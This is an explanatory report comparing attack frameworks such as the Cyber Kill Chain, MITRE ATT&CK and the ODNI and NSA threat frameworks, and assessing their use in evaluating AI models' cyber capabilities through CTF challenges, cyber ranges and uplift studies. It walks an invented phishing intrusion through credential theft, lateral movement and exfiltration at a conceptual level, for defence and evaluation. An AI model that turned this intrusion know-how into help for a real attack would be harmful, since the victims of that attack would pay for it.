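# Offensive Cybersecurity Frameworks and Their Use in Measuring the Cyber Capabilities of AI Systems

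## What attack frameworks describe and what a test of an AI system needs

An offensive cybersecurity framework is a shared scheme for describing attacks on computer systems. Some frameworks split an attack into stages. Others list the methods attackers use, the kinds of software flaw they exploit, or the resources they have. The frameworks are called "offensive" because they describe attacks, though most of the people who wrote them were defenders. Security teams use them to write up incidents, exchange information and decide where to spend money on protection. The attacks they describe are mostly intrusions. An intrusion is an attacker's unauthorised entry into a computer system or network and what the attacker does there afterwards.

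AI developers have recently begun using these attack frameworks to estimate how much an AI model could contribute to an attack. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, has published a risk framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers who map out how an attacker might misuse a model often start from the Cyber Kill Chain, a model of the stages of an intrusion, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. But a framework can describe attacks very well and still be a poor way to measure whether a person or an AI model is able to carry them out.

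### An invented intrusion

A small example helps to keep the frameworks apart. It is invented, and ordinary on purpose.

An attacker wants the customer records of a mid-sized company. The attacker emails the company's accountant an infected invoice, and the accountant opens it. The file exploits a flaw in the program that displays it, so the attacker's code runs on the accountant's computer. The attacker takes the passwords stored there, uses one of them to log in to the company's file server, and copies the customer records to a machine outside the company.

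The people involved would describe this differently. The mail administrator would report a fraudulent email and the software supplier a bug. The file server's administrator might notice nothing odd, because the login used a correct password.

### Why defenders wanted a shared vocabulary

That kind of disagreement was common across the field in the late 1990s. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wrote that nobody could combine or compare the incident data that organisations were collecting, because each organisation used its own terms. They had experience with incidents reported between 1989 and 1997 to the CERT Coordination Center, the response team that the US defence research agency DARPA set up after the Internet Worm of 1988. Existing lists of attack types, one of them 96 terms long, did not help much. Two analysts could easily classify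 the same attack differently, because the terms overlapped (a virus can contain a logic bomb) and real attackers use several methods at once. Howard and Longstaff proposed breaking each attack into five parts: the tool the attacker uses, the vulnerability it exploits, the action the attacker performs, the target of that action, and the unauthorised result.

Individual flaws were named even less consistently. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) reproduces a 1998 table in which twelve organisations use twelve different names for one well-known flaw in a web phone-book program. Mann and Christey describe the same problem in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999). They were trying to connect the security tools of their employer, MITRE, a non-profit company that gives technical support to the US government. When they looked up flaws in NFS,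 a system for sharing files over a network, one scanner had 13 separate probes, all citing the same 6 public advisories. One database returned 20 hits and another returned 4. They could not tell how many flaws there really were.

They proposed naming security problems first and classifying them later. They pointed out that chemists had Lavoisier's list of 33 elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table. MITRE launched its list of security problems, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in September 1999 with 321 entries. By May 2002, its website tracked about 4,350 named problems, including candidates still under review.

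CVE was meant partly for measurement from the start. Mann and Christey wanted to know which of their tools could identify the most vulnerabilities. According to an introductory MITRE handout on CVE, each vendor had counted detections in its own way, so buyers had no standard basis for evaluating products. A common list of names let buyers check one narrow thing, how many known flaws a product detects.

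Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), working at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, presented the Cyber Kill Chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* as a way to defend against well-resourced intruders who return to the same targets for years, often with exploits for flaws that nobody has yet patched. They argued that conventional incident response rested on two mistaken assumptions, that the response should begin after the break-in and that a fixable flaw had caused it. The Kill Chain is a stage model, meaning that it divides an intrusion into ordered phases. The intruder has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt.

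ATT&CK began in exercises at MITRE, where one team imitated real attackers and another tried to catch them. Adam Pennington, who leads the project, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that the two teams had no way to talk to each other until a colleague's group drew up a spreadsheet of observed attacker behaviours. The first version dates from September 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the public release of May 2015, which held 96 techniques (ways of reaching a goal) under 9 tactics (the attacker's immediate goals, such as stealing credentials). It covered only attacks on Windows networks. MITRE added macOS, Linux and mobile phones in 2017, cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020, and the catalogue has since grown to more than 600 techniques and sub-techniques.

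AI came into this history late. The Frontier Model Forum's list of published AI cyber evaluations starts in 2023, and one entry from that year already tests what language models know about ATT&CK.

### Five things a framework can classify

Between them, these schemes classify at least five different kinds of things, and much confusion comes from treating the schemes as rivals.

| What the framework classifies | The invoice intrusion seen this way | Example |
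|---|---|---|
| The stage of an attack | How far the attacker has got: the invoice has arrived, the code is running, the records are leaving | Cyber Kill Chain |
| The attacker's behaviour | What the attacker does and why: takes stored passwords in order to log in elsewhere | MITRE ATT&CK |
| The flaw exploited | The type of mistake in the document reader | Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of types of software weakness |
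| The skill of the operator | What the person at the keyboard has to know and be able to do | NICE Framework, a US government catalogue of cybersecurity work, knowledge and skills |
| The strength of the attacker | The money, staff, time and tools behind the attempt | Attacker tiers, such as the five operational capacity levels of the research organisation RAND |

The answer in one row reveals little about the answers in the others. A novice with a ready-made tool and an expert who wrote the exploit from scratch can use the same flaw in the document reader. A well-funded intelligence service may open with the same sort of email as a petty criminal. Many of the groups recorded in ATT&CK share techniques, so Strom and colleagues advise against identifying an attacker from techniques alone. This overlap also makes techniques a weak guide to how capable an attacker is.

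If an AI model writes a convincing fake invoice, analysts can use an attack framework to classify that contribution by stage and behaviour. The classification does not show whether the model could have found the flaw in the document reader, how skilled a person would have to be to use the model's help, or which class of attacker would gain from it.

### What a measure of capability needs

Howard and Longstaff wrote that the categories in a satisfactory classification should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. These are sensible criteria for a classification, though they conceded that any real scheme would fall short on some of them. But a scheme could meet all six and still not show whether one category is harder than another. A measure of an AI system's capabilities must meet further conditions.

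A test of an AI system needs units that can be tested one at a time. Stages of an attack are hard to test this way because each depends on the ones before it. To test whether a model can take passwords from an accountant's computer, an evaluator has to give it a computer that somebody has already broken into and decide what to tell it about the break-in. Techniques are hard to test for a different reason. One technique can cover many procedures, which are the specific ways attackers carry it out. For example, Strom and colleagues note that an attacker can look up a machine's network settings with the Windows program ipconfig or with a command in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. They warn defenders against watching for only one of the two. For an evaluator, this means that success with one procedure does not show that a model has mastered the technique.

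ATT&CK lists techniques because attackers use them, and it doesn't rank them by difficulty. It includes looking up network settings, which takes a single command, and stealing passwords from a computer's memory, which is harder. A score that counted techniques would give a model the same credit for each, so two models with equal scores might differ greatly in ability.

A test also needs a rule for success, fixed in advance. In Howard and Longstaff's scheme, an event is an action meant to change the state of a target, whether or not it works, so a login attempt with a wrong password counts. This suits an investigator, for whom a failed attempt is evidence, but an evaluator has to know whether the login worked. The rule also has to cover less obvious cases. In the invoice intrusion, it should specify whether the model succeeds once it can open the customer records or only once it has sent a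 copy outside the organization, and whether it fails if it sets off an alarm.

Weights matter because some steps of an attack hold attackers back more than others. A defender who follows Hutchins and colleagues can stop an intrusion at any phase, but someone estimating the effect of AI needs to know which steps were the obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum calls these steps bottlenecks and advises developers to look for them. A model that can extract stored passwords changes little if free tools already do so, while a model that finds an unknown flaw in the document reader changes a great deal if finding one was the hard part. An average over all the steps would hide this difference.

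A record of past attacks is weakest on the last condition, coverage. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, with some published research on new techniques. Strom and colleagues add that ATT&CK is not a checklist, that covering every technique is unrealistic, and that readers who want a list of ways to attack software should turn to CWE and a related catalogue. Defenders with limited time do well to focus on what attackers have actually done, but AI developers have other things to cover too. Nearly all the companies in the Forum's comparison treat the discovery of zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker, as a major warning sign. Most also watch for a model that carries out a whole attack without human help. Such an attack depends on orchestration, which means choosing,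 ordering and linking steps, and a model could do well on every step separately but still combine them badly.

### How evaluators test AI systems

Four types of test come up again and again, and each meets some of these conditions better than others.

In a knowledge test, a model answers multiple-choice or open-ended written questions about cybersecurity. These tests are cheap to run, easy to repeat and often marked automatically, but a model that can explain how password theft works may still be unable to steal a password.

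In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model gets a self-contained security puzzle, usually with a command line and some hacking tools, and has to find a hidden string called the flag. The flag makes success easy to check. But unlike a real attacker, the model is told that there is something to find. The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that models may have seen published solutions during training.

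A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model can safely try a multi-step attack. In a range, the model would have to decide for itself how to get from the accountant's computer to the file server, so ranges are the most natural place to test orchestration. The Forum's main reservation is that these networks may have no defenders.

In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people an AI system and another group only existing resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well the groups do at the same security tasks. Uplift is the difference between the groups in what they can do, or in how fast or at what scale they can do it.

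Scores from CTF challenges and cyber ranges also depend on scaffolding, the code and tools that let a model run commands and keep track of its work over many steps. Developers build their own scaffolding without a common standard, and the Forum acknowledges that this makes results from different companies hard to compare. The Forum also thinks no single test is likely to show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it doesn't say which combination of tests would.

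Some kinds of test are used much more than others. The Forum lists a little over forty evaluations published from 2023 to 2025, though it does not claim the list is complete. Twenty of them include CTF challenges and eight include a cyber range. Only two include an uplift study, both from Meta, although almost all the thresholds that the Forum's members have set for themselves depend on how much a model would help a human attacker.

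## Stages of an intrusion: the Cyber Kill Chain and its successors

The Cyber Kill Chain takes its name and logic from military targeting. US doctrine breaks an attack on a target into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the effects. Military planners call this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The US Air Force used it to look for gaps in its own surveillance. Other analysts applied it to the enemy. To counter homemade bombs, for example, they traced the process from funding to explosion and looked for places to intervene. Hutchins and colleagues did the same for intrusions, setting out the steps an intruder has to take, in order, so that a defender could see where to interrupt the sequence.

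### The seven stages

In their account, an intruder builds something that can cross a trusted boundary, gains a foothold on the other side, and works from there. They divide this into seven stages, which cover most of the invoice intrusion from the previous section.

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by searching conference websites and mailing lists for email addresses. In the invoice intrusion, the attacker finds out who does the company's accounts.
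2. Weaponization. The attacker packs an exploit together with a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine. An automated tool usually does the packing. The infected invoice is the product.
3. Delivery. The attacker gets the package to the target. Lockheed Martin's incident response team mostly saw three routes between 2004 and 2010: email attachments, websites and USB drives. Here it is an email.
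4. Exploitation. The attacker's code starts to run. Usually it takes advantage of a flaw in an application or operating system, but the attacker may also trick the user or rely on a feature that runs code automatically. Here the accountant opens the invoice, and the flaw in the document reader does the rest.
5. Installation. The attacker installs a trojan or backdoor in order to keep access to the machine.
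6. Command and control. The compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker controls. From then on the attacker can operate the machine by hand from a distance.
7. Actions on objectives. Only now does the attacker pursue the original goal. This is usually to collect and remove data, but it may be to alter or destroy data, or to use the machine as a base for lateral movement, which means moving on to other machines in the network. Taking the accountant's passwords, logging in to the file server and copying the customer records all belong here.

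The invented intrusion, as described, includes no backdoor or control server. An analyst using the Kill Chain would reasonably look for both, but the attacker may not have used either. The code in the invoice could have collected the passwords and sent them out once, which would be enough if the file server accepts logins from outside. The Kill Chain also groups three quite different acts on two machines into its last stage.

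### Why one broken stage should be enough

An attack must complete all seven stages to succeed, so the defender can stop it at any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the defences at each stage, and that the chances are independent. Although each defence is weak, the attacker completes all seven stages only about 48% of the time. But an attacker who makes five independent attempts succeeds at least once about 96% of the time. This matters because breaking one stage stops only that attempt, and the intruders that Lockheed Martin worried about kept returning for years.

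According to the paper, the attempts are linked because intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure; building everything anew each time would cost too much. Each attempt leaves the defender with indicators, which are pieces of information about the intrusion, such as a network address, a file's digital fingerprint or a pattern of behaviour. If defenders act on these indicators faster than the intruders change their habits, each new attempt costs the intruders more.

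For this to work, defenders have to study the whole chain each time, including the stages they didn't see. If they discover an intruder at the command and control stage, they work backwards to find out how the malicious file arrived and what it exploited. If they block an email at delivery, they take the attachment apart to see what it would have done. Otherwise the same backdoor could arrive by another route and they wouldn't recognise it.

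The Cyber Kill Chain paper includes a matrix for planning defences. Its rows are the seven stages, and its columns are six things a defender can do to an attacker: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. These six actions come from US military doctrine on information operations. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect an exploit, a patch can deny it, and data execution prevention (a safeguard against running code from memory meant for data) can disrupt it.

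| Stage | Defensive measures in the matrix |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Analysis of website traffic; firewall rules |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection; network intrusion prevention |
| Delivery | Vigilant users; proxy filters; virus scanning in transit; queuing |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine; patches; data execution prevention |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine; confining a program to part of the file system; antivirus software |
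| Command and control | Network intrusion detection; firewall rules; network intrusion prevention; deliberately slow connections; redirected lookups of internet addresses |
| Actions on objectives | Audit logs; controls on network traffic; decoy systems |

Only 22 of the 42 cells are filled. Command and control has five entries, while reconnaissance and weaponization have two each. This makes sense because an attacker does most of that early work on machines the defender cannot see.

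Defenders can also use the matrix to measure their own performance. The paper illustrates this with three attempts by one group over seven months, all of which fail. In December, the defenders detect the weaponization and block the delivery, and discover a zero-day exploit for which they have no defence. In March, the attackers reuse the exploit but change the packaging and the delivery route, and both of the earlier defences miss the attack. By June, the defenders have defences at every stage from weaponization to command and control. A count of break-ins would be zero for all three months, but the stage-by-stage record shows how much the defences varied and where to spend money next.

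This measures the defender, though. The paper records which stages had defences at the time of each attempt and does not try to score the attacker's capability.

### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's evidence is a case from Lockheed Martin's own network. On 3 March 2009, five people received an email about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF file exploited a flaw that Adobe had documented on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March. The file contained a program to install a backdoor and a harmless document to show the reader. The document was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, so the analysts could tell where the attackers had done some of their reconnaissance.

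Another email came from the same address the next day, this time about a missile defence conference. The recipients and the network address behind the message were new, but the exploit, the installer and the encryption key that hid the files were the same.

The email of 23 March looked quite different. It came from a new sender, had the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", and carried a PowerPoint attachment that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch on 12 May. But the attackers had connected to their webmail service from the same network address as on 4 March. They had also hidden the files with the same simple encryption method, though with a new key, and had used the same installer and backdoor. The defenders recognised the overlap and stopped the intrusion at the delivery stage.

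The case supports the claim that a new exploit is not enough if the attacker reuses everything around it, but it is weak evidence for anything broader. The paper illustrates its method with one campaign, which its authors selected and which targeted their own employer, and it has no comparison with a company that defended itself differently. The attackers also made detection easier by sending the same backdoor three times in three weeks. Because the defenders stopped every attempt, the last row in the table of findings, actions on objectives, is marked "N/A" all three times, and the case study contains no information about what intruders do once they are inside.

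### Objections and replies

Many critics think the model fits only attacks in which an outsider sends in malware. *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) quotes Patrick Reidy, who spoke about insider threats at the FBI, as saying that the model is excellent for external attacks but doesn't quite work for insiders. An employee with a valid login can copy customer records without building, sending or installing malware. An outsider who has bought an employee's password can do much the same.

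Such cases arguably fall outside the scope Hutchins and colleagues set. They said they were writing about espionage by well-resourced outside groups, and added only that intrusions might be one instance of a broader class of problem. Their exploitation stage also allows for tricking a person instead of a program. But malware is central to the model, which defines weaponization as packing a trojan with an exploit and installation as putting a trojan or backdoor on the victim's machine. The stated scope therefore defends the paper, but not the use of its seven stages as a general description of cyberattacks.

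The fixed order is a more serious problem, because the central argument depends on it. Microsoft notes in its introduction to the Kill Chain for customers that attackers do not always follow every stage. A perfect defence against installation does not stop an attacker who can skip it. A supporter of the model can make the weaker claim that most intrusions of the kind Lockheed Martin faced go through these stages, and that the order helps an analyst work out what must have happened earlier. This is useful in an investigation, but it no longer guarantees that breaking one stage stops the attacker.

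The Kill Chain also crowds everything after entry into one or two stages. Hutchins and colleagues did this on purpose. They criticised the "exploitation life cycle", published by the security company Mandiant in 2010, for dealing with what happens after a compromise. They wanted to move detection to the stages before the attacker gets in, when prevention is still possible. A company that wants to keep intruders out may reasonably accept less detail about what follows, but a stage called "actions on objectives" gives little help to one that already has an intruder inside.

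Legal scholars and social scientists have made broader criticisms. *Comprehensive Cyberattack Chain*, a 2023 research paper from the University of Amsterdam, describes the best-known models, including the Kill Chain, as technological and mainly reactive, and notes that they leave out attacks that work by spreading false information online. "Reactive" is a little unfair, since the Kill Chain was meant to help defenders act before a break-in, but its method does depend on learning from earlier attempts by the same group. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues that the model's ready-made categories shape what practitioners recognise as a threat. This seems right, and it matters for test design, because anyone who builds a test from these categories can easily leave out a threat that has no stage of its own.

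### How widely people use it

There is a good deal of evidence that the security industry has adopted the Kill Chain more widely than some accounts suggest. In July 2012, the year after the paper appeared, MITRE (2012) advised defenders stage by stage, for example to search open sources for warnings of reconnaissance and to analyse captured files for traces of weaponization. In March 2014, a US Senate committee published a "kill chain" analysis of the previous year's data breach at the retailer Target, which identified several stages where the company's controls had failed to stop or detect the attackers.

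Muller observed cybersecurity organisations in Norway, the United States and the UK between 2018 and 2020 and interviewed practitioners in eight countries. She says the model is widely used in both government and private training, citing training guides and threat reports from governments and security firms. These documents show that people teach and cite the model, but not how many use it in their daily work. She also describes ATT&CK as the current industry standard for understanding and communicating how attacks work.

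Many professionals know the Kill Chain and think in its terms, so "limited adoption" is wrong in that sense. The phrase may be more accurate for detailed daily work, where ATT&CK has largely replaced the Kill Chain. The head of one European response team told Muller that the Kill Chain is "a way of thinking", which is perhaps the best description of its present role.

### The Unified Kill Chain

The Unified Kill Chain is an attempt to improve the Cyber Kill Chain while still describing an intrusion as a sequence. It combines elements of the Kill Chain and ATT&CK and has 18 phases. Pols developed it in 2017 with the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, in a master's thesis at Leiden University titled *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. He designed it to analyse and compare attacks by Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

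The longer list mainly addresses the complaint about what happens after entry. In the invoice intrusion, stealing the passwords, logging in to the file server and copying the records are each a separate phase. Pols also wanted to restore the time order that ATT&CK's tactics lack, since a list of the tactics used in an attack doesn't show which came first.

The model only partly resolves the objection about fixed order. Its 18 phases are ones that may occur in an end-to-end attack, so an attacker can skip some. This makes the model more realistic, but a defender now has to know which phases a particular attacker needs. Hutchins and colleagues could promise that breaking any one stage defeats the attempt because they held every stage to be necessary.

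### The US government's frameworks

The US government, by contrast, wanted a stage model to make reports comparable. Policymakers had noticed that agencies described cyber activity in different ways, and that government, universities and companies were using more than a dozen analytic models between them. From 2012, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, worked with other agencies on a common scheme.

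ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* says the scheme was meant as a "Universal Translator" between existing models, not a replacement for them. Mapping each model once to a common reference is easier than mapping every model to every other. With twelve models, that means 12 mappings instead of 66.

The framework has only four stages. *ODNI Common Cyber Threat Framework*, an article in Small Wars Journal, reproduces definitions from the official lexicon. The table paraphrases these definitions and lists some of the attackers' objectives at each stage.

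| Stage | Definition | Objectives at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | What attackers, their leaders or their sponsors do to get ready: set a strategy, choose victims, secure resources, assess the victim's systems | Plan; do research; develop tools; conduct reconnaissance |
| Engagement | What attackers do before they have access, with the intention of gaining it | Interact with the victim; deliver a payload; exploit vulnerabilities |
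| Presence | What attackers do once they have access, so that they can operate at will | Establish control; hide; expand; persist |
| Effect/Consequence | The outcome for the victim's systems and data | Deny access; extract, alter or destroy data |

The main dividing line is the point at which the attacker gains access. ODNI's *Common Cyber Threat Framework* (2017), a set of briefing slides, puts Preparation and Engagement "left of intrusion" and the other two stages to the right. The slides also arrange the scheme in four layers, which from top to bottom are stages, objectives, the actions an attacker takes to reach those objectives, and indicators, which here mean individual pieces of intelligence data.

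The layers let analysts give a minister's adviser a broad summary and a technician more detail. In ODNI's (2017) example, an analyst tags a report of an attempted delivery as "Engagement" at the top layer and "Deliver Payload" at the next, and can mark the other three stages "N/A". The tags also help agencies avoid counting the same incident twice.

This use does not require an attack to pass through every stage, so much of the objection to linear models does not apply. A report can cover an attack that never gets inside the target, because Engagement includes temporary disruptions from outside.

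There is some testimony that the common terms helped. Erin Joe, who directed the government's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), told Federal News Network (*CTIIC is challenging the assumption of cyber information sharing*) that agencies came to a joint call prepared to say what they knew and did not know in the framework's terms, and that a clear picture emerged quickly. Her organisation promoted the framework, so she had reason to speak well of it, and she was describing only one occasion.

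ODNI's four stages are too coarse for technical analysis, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote a more detailed extension with five stages (NSA, 2018). The new stage, Administration, covers an attacker's everyday work outside any particular operation, such as planning, obtaining money, training staff and identifying gaps in its own tools. Preparation then means researching specific targets and setting up the infrastructure to attack them. Engagement, Presence and Effect roughly keep their meanings from ODNI's scheme.

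Each stage contains several objectives, and each objective contains named actions. Presence alone has six objectives: execution, internal reconnaissance, privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights), credential access, lateral movement and persistence. The invoice intrusion looks like this in the three schemes:

| Event | Cyber Kill Chain | ODNI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds out who does the accounts | Reconnaissance | Preparation | Preparation: reconnaissance |
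| The attacker builds the infected invoice | Weaponization | Preparation | Preparation: staging |
| The attacker emails it | Delivery | Engagement | Engagement: delivery |
| The accountant opens it and the code runs | Exploitation | Engagement | Engagement: exploitation |
| The attacker takes the stored passwords | Actions on objectives | Presence | Presence: credential access |
| The attacker logs in to the file server | Actions on objectives | Presence | Presence: lateral movement |
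| The attacker copies the records out | Actions on objectives | Effect/Consequence | Effect: exfiltrate |

NSA's definitions also address the objection about malware. A payload can be as simple as something an attacker says to an employee to obtain information, and an insider can deliver it. The stages are less strictly ordered, so an attacker who has gained access may establish persistence at any time. Command and control, evasion, and what NSA calls "analysis, evaluation, and feedback" (continually reviewing and adjusting the operation) belong to no single stage.

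### What an AI evaluator can take from a stage model

A stage model is a good way to find gaps in a set of tests. An evaluator can match each test to the stage it covers and see which stages have no tests. For example, a developer that has tested an AI model only on finding and exploiting software flaws would see that it has no evidence about reconnaissance or command and control. Google DeepMind's researchers have used the Kill Chain's seven stages to organise an evaluation in this way.

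The choice of intrusion model affects which gaps an evaluator finds. An evaluator who uses the seven original stages from Hutchins and colleagues could have a test for every stage and still not test whether an AI system can avoid detection, because evasion is not one of the stages. NSA's list includes evasion, as well as the continual review and adjustment of an operation, which is close to what this report calls orchestration. NSA's list is longer and less elegant, but it is probably better for checking coverage.

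But a filled row shows little about how much the evaluator has tested. NSA's "credential access" is only one of six objectives in a single stage, yet it covers extracting passwords from a system, capturing them from network traffic, recording a user's keystrokes, hijacking active sessions and searching files for passwords. Evaluators who use cyber ranges avoid this problem by defining much smaller steps for one specific attack.

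Like ATT&CK, stage models do not measure difficulty. In the Lockheed Martin case, the email of 23 March had a new subject line and a new zero-day exploit. The table in Hutchins and colleagues' paper lists both as new entries, one under delivery and one under exploitation, although a subject line is easy to write and obtaining an unknown flaw in PowerPoint takes rare skill or the money to buy one. Hutchins and colleagues recognised that the resources attackers spend mattered, but left modelling them to later research. The Information Sharing Environment, a US government programme, describes sorting activity into ODNI's stages by the seriousness of the incident. But a late-stage attack is serious because of the harm it can now do, whether or not it was hard to get that far.

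The rule that one broken stage defeats the attacker is also risky to apply to AI systems, because a model need not carry out the whole attack. If a model fails at delivery but can find the flaw in the document reader, a criminal who could not find the flaw alone can write the email and use the model for the rest. An evaluator who treated the failure at delivery as a broken chain would wrongly report that the model posed no danger.

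## MITRE ATT&amp;CK: a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour

A stage model shows roughly how far an intruder has got, but little about the methods used. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of those methods, sorted by purpose. It is the framework that AI developers and evaluators are most tempted to use as a scoresheet, because its hundreds of numbered entries look easy to count.

### From a research network to a public catalogue

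In 2010, MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), a research environment where researchers could install tools on a live part of the company's network and test ideas for detecting intruders who had already broken in. The exercises between MITRE's attacking and defending teams took place there. Strom and colleagues say the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented attacker behaviour.

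This measure required a list of documented behaviour, which the first ATT&CK model provided in September 2013. The attacking team used it to plan scenarios and the defending team used it to track progress. So ATT&CK was used in measurement from the start, but to measure the defence rather than the attack. Conditions were also favourable, since MITRE ran both teams and could find out exactly what the attackers had done.

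Between its public release in 2015 and April 2018, the catalogue grew from 96 techniques to 219. By then, some entries were very broad and others described a single narrow trick. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues explain that this made the catalogue hard to display and the purpose of some techniques hard to understand. MITRE responded by turning many narrow entries into sub-techniques of broader ones. The current catalogue has only slightly more techniques for company networks than the 2018 one, but it also has hundreds of sub-techniques. Technique counts from 2018 and today are therefore not directly comparable.

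### How the parts fit together

ATT&CK links its tactics and techniques to several other kinds of entry. The table illustrates these with one example from Strom and colleagues, in which the group APT28 (also called Fancy Bear) steals passwords from LSASS, the part of Windows that handles logins.

| Part | What it records | Example | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal | Credential Access | TA0006 |
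| Technique | A way of reaching the goal | OS Credential Dumping | T1003 |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of the technique | LSASS Memory | T1003.001 |
| Procedure | What a particular attacker or tool did | APT28 uses PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and read passwords from its memory | None |
| Group | A named attacker | APT28 | G0007 |
| Software | A tool or piece of malware | Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords | S0002 |
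| Mitigation | A type of measure that can prevent a technique | Credential Access Protection | M1043 |

These parts do not form a strict hierarchy. A technique can serve several tactics. A sub-technique has only one parent technique, but it need not serve every tactic its parent serves. One procedure can also involve several techniques. The APT28 example counts as PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory.

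MITRE links a group to a technique when its members carried out the technique themselves. If malware did it without their involvement, MITRE records the technique under the malware and links the malware to the group. This distinction is useful for AI evaluation because a model that runs Mimikatz has done something different from a model that writes a program to replace it.

Evaluators can test procedures most directly, because a procedure is specific enough to work or fail. But ATT&CK collects procedures as examples and gives them no identifiers, so a list of technique numbers leaves out the specific steps a model took.

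### What gets into the catalogue

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". Most of the incident reports behind it concern advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that pursue the same targets over a long time. When MITRE lists a technique under a group, it has to cite a publicly available source that explains how the group used it. It does not accept leaked or classified material for these entries.

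Strom and colleagues allow more kinds of evidence for the techniques themselves:

- A public source reports that attackers use the technique.
- A non-public source reports its use, and the technique is already publicly known.
- Attackers are probably using it, but nobody reports it, for instance because the source is sensitive.
- Red teams, which are security staff who simulate attacks, have published it, but nobody is known to have seen attackers use it.

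The curators use their discretion in the last two cases. "Observed" is therefore accurate for most of the catalogue, but not for every entry.

The paper justifies the link to real incidents by saying it keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use "due to difficulty of use or low utility". This is a serious problem for anyone assessing AI, because ATT&CK is least likely to contain methods that take too much skill or patience for human attackers, and a capable model could make those methods practical.

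The evidence is also uneven. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims and investigators never publicly report the vast majority of incidents they discover, and that fewer reports cover persistent groups' attacks on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows. A method may therefore be missing from ATT&CK because attackers don't use it or because nobody has written about it.

### The invoice intrusion in ATT&CK terms

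Here is how an analyst might code the invented intrusion from the first section:

| Event | Tactic | Technique or sub-technique |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds out who does the accounts | Reconnaissance (TA0043) | Gather Victim Org Information: Identify Roles (T1591.004) |
| The attacker builds the infected invoice | Resource Development (TA0042) | Develop Capabilities: Malware (T1587.001) |
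| The attacker emails it | Initial Access (TA0001) | Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| The accountant opens it | Execution (TA0002) | User Execution: Malicious File (T1204.002) |
| The flaw in the document reader lets the code run | Execution (TA0002) | Exploitation for Client Execution (T1203) |
| The attacker takes the stored passwords | Credential Access (TA0006) | Credentials from Password Stores (T1555) |
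| The attacker logs in to the file server | Lateral Movement (TA0008) | Remote Services (T1021), using Valid Accounts (T1078) |
| The attacker gathers the customer records | Collection (TA0009) | Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) |
| The attacker copies them to an outside machine | Exfiltration (TA0010) | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) |

The Cyber Kill Chain puts everything from the stored passwords onwards into one stage, "actions on objectives", while ATT&CK spreads it over four tactics. NSA's framework makes similar distinctions, so ATT&CK's main advantage is the specific techniques in the right-hand column. An analyst who looks up T1555 can find which groups use the technique, which software carries it out, how a defender might notice it and how to prevent it, whereas the Kill Chain stage alone is too broad to look up these details.

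The table also separates the accountant's mistake from the flaw in the document reader. The Kill Chain groups both under exploitation, but they need different remedies. Training might stop the accountant from opening the file, and a patch would close the flaw.

Strom and colleagues call ATT&CK a mid-level model, between stage models and exploit databases. They think stage models are too general to connect an attacker's individual actions with particular defences. Exploit databases describe individual flaws in detail but leave out when an attacker would use them and how hard that would be. ATT&CK supplies some of that context.

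### Why the columns are not a timeline

MITRE displays ATT&CK as a matrix with tactics as columns and techniques listed underneath. It defines every column by what the attacker "is trying to" do, such as steal account names and passwords, not by when it happens. The matrix for company networks still resembles a kill chain because its columns run from Reconnaissance on the left to Impact on the right.

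The left-to-right order of the columns isn't a timeline of an attack. Command and Control is to the right of Collection, although an attacker who operates a machine remotely usually needs a connection to it before collecting anything. Discovery (finding out about the victim's systems) has one column, but an intruder may repeat it on every new machine. MITRE lists Valid Accounts under several tactics because an attacker can use a stolen login to enter a network, stay there or gain higher permissions. As O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* notes, the order of tactics changes with the target and with the attacker's skills and resources.

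This avoids the main objection to the Cyber Kill Chain, which is that attackers can skip its stages. But the Kill Chain's main argument also doesn't apply to ATT&CK, because a defender has no reason to think that blocking one column will stop an attack.

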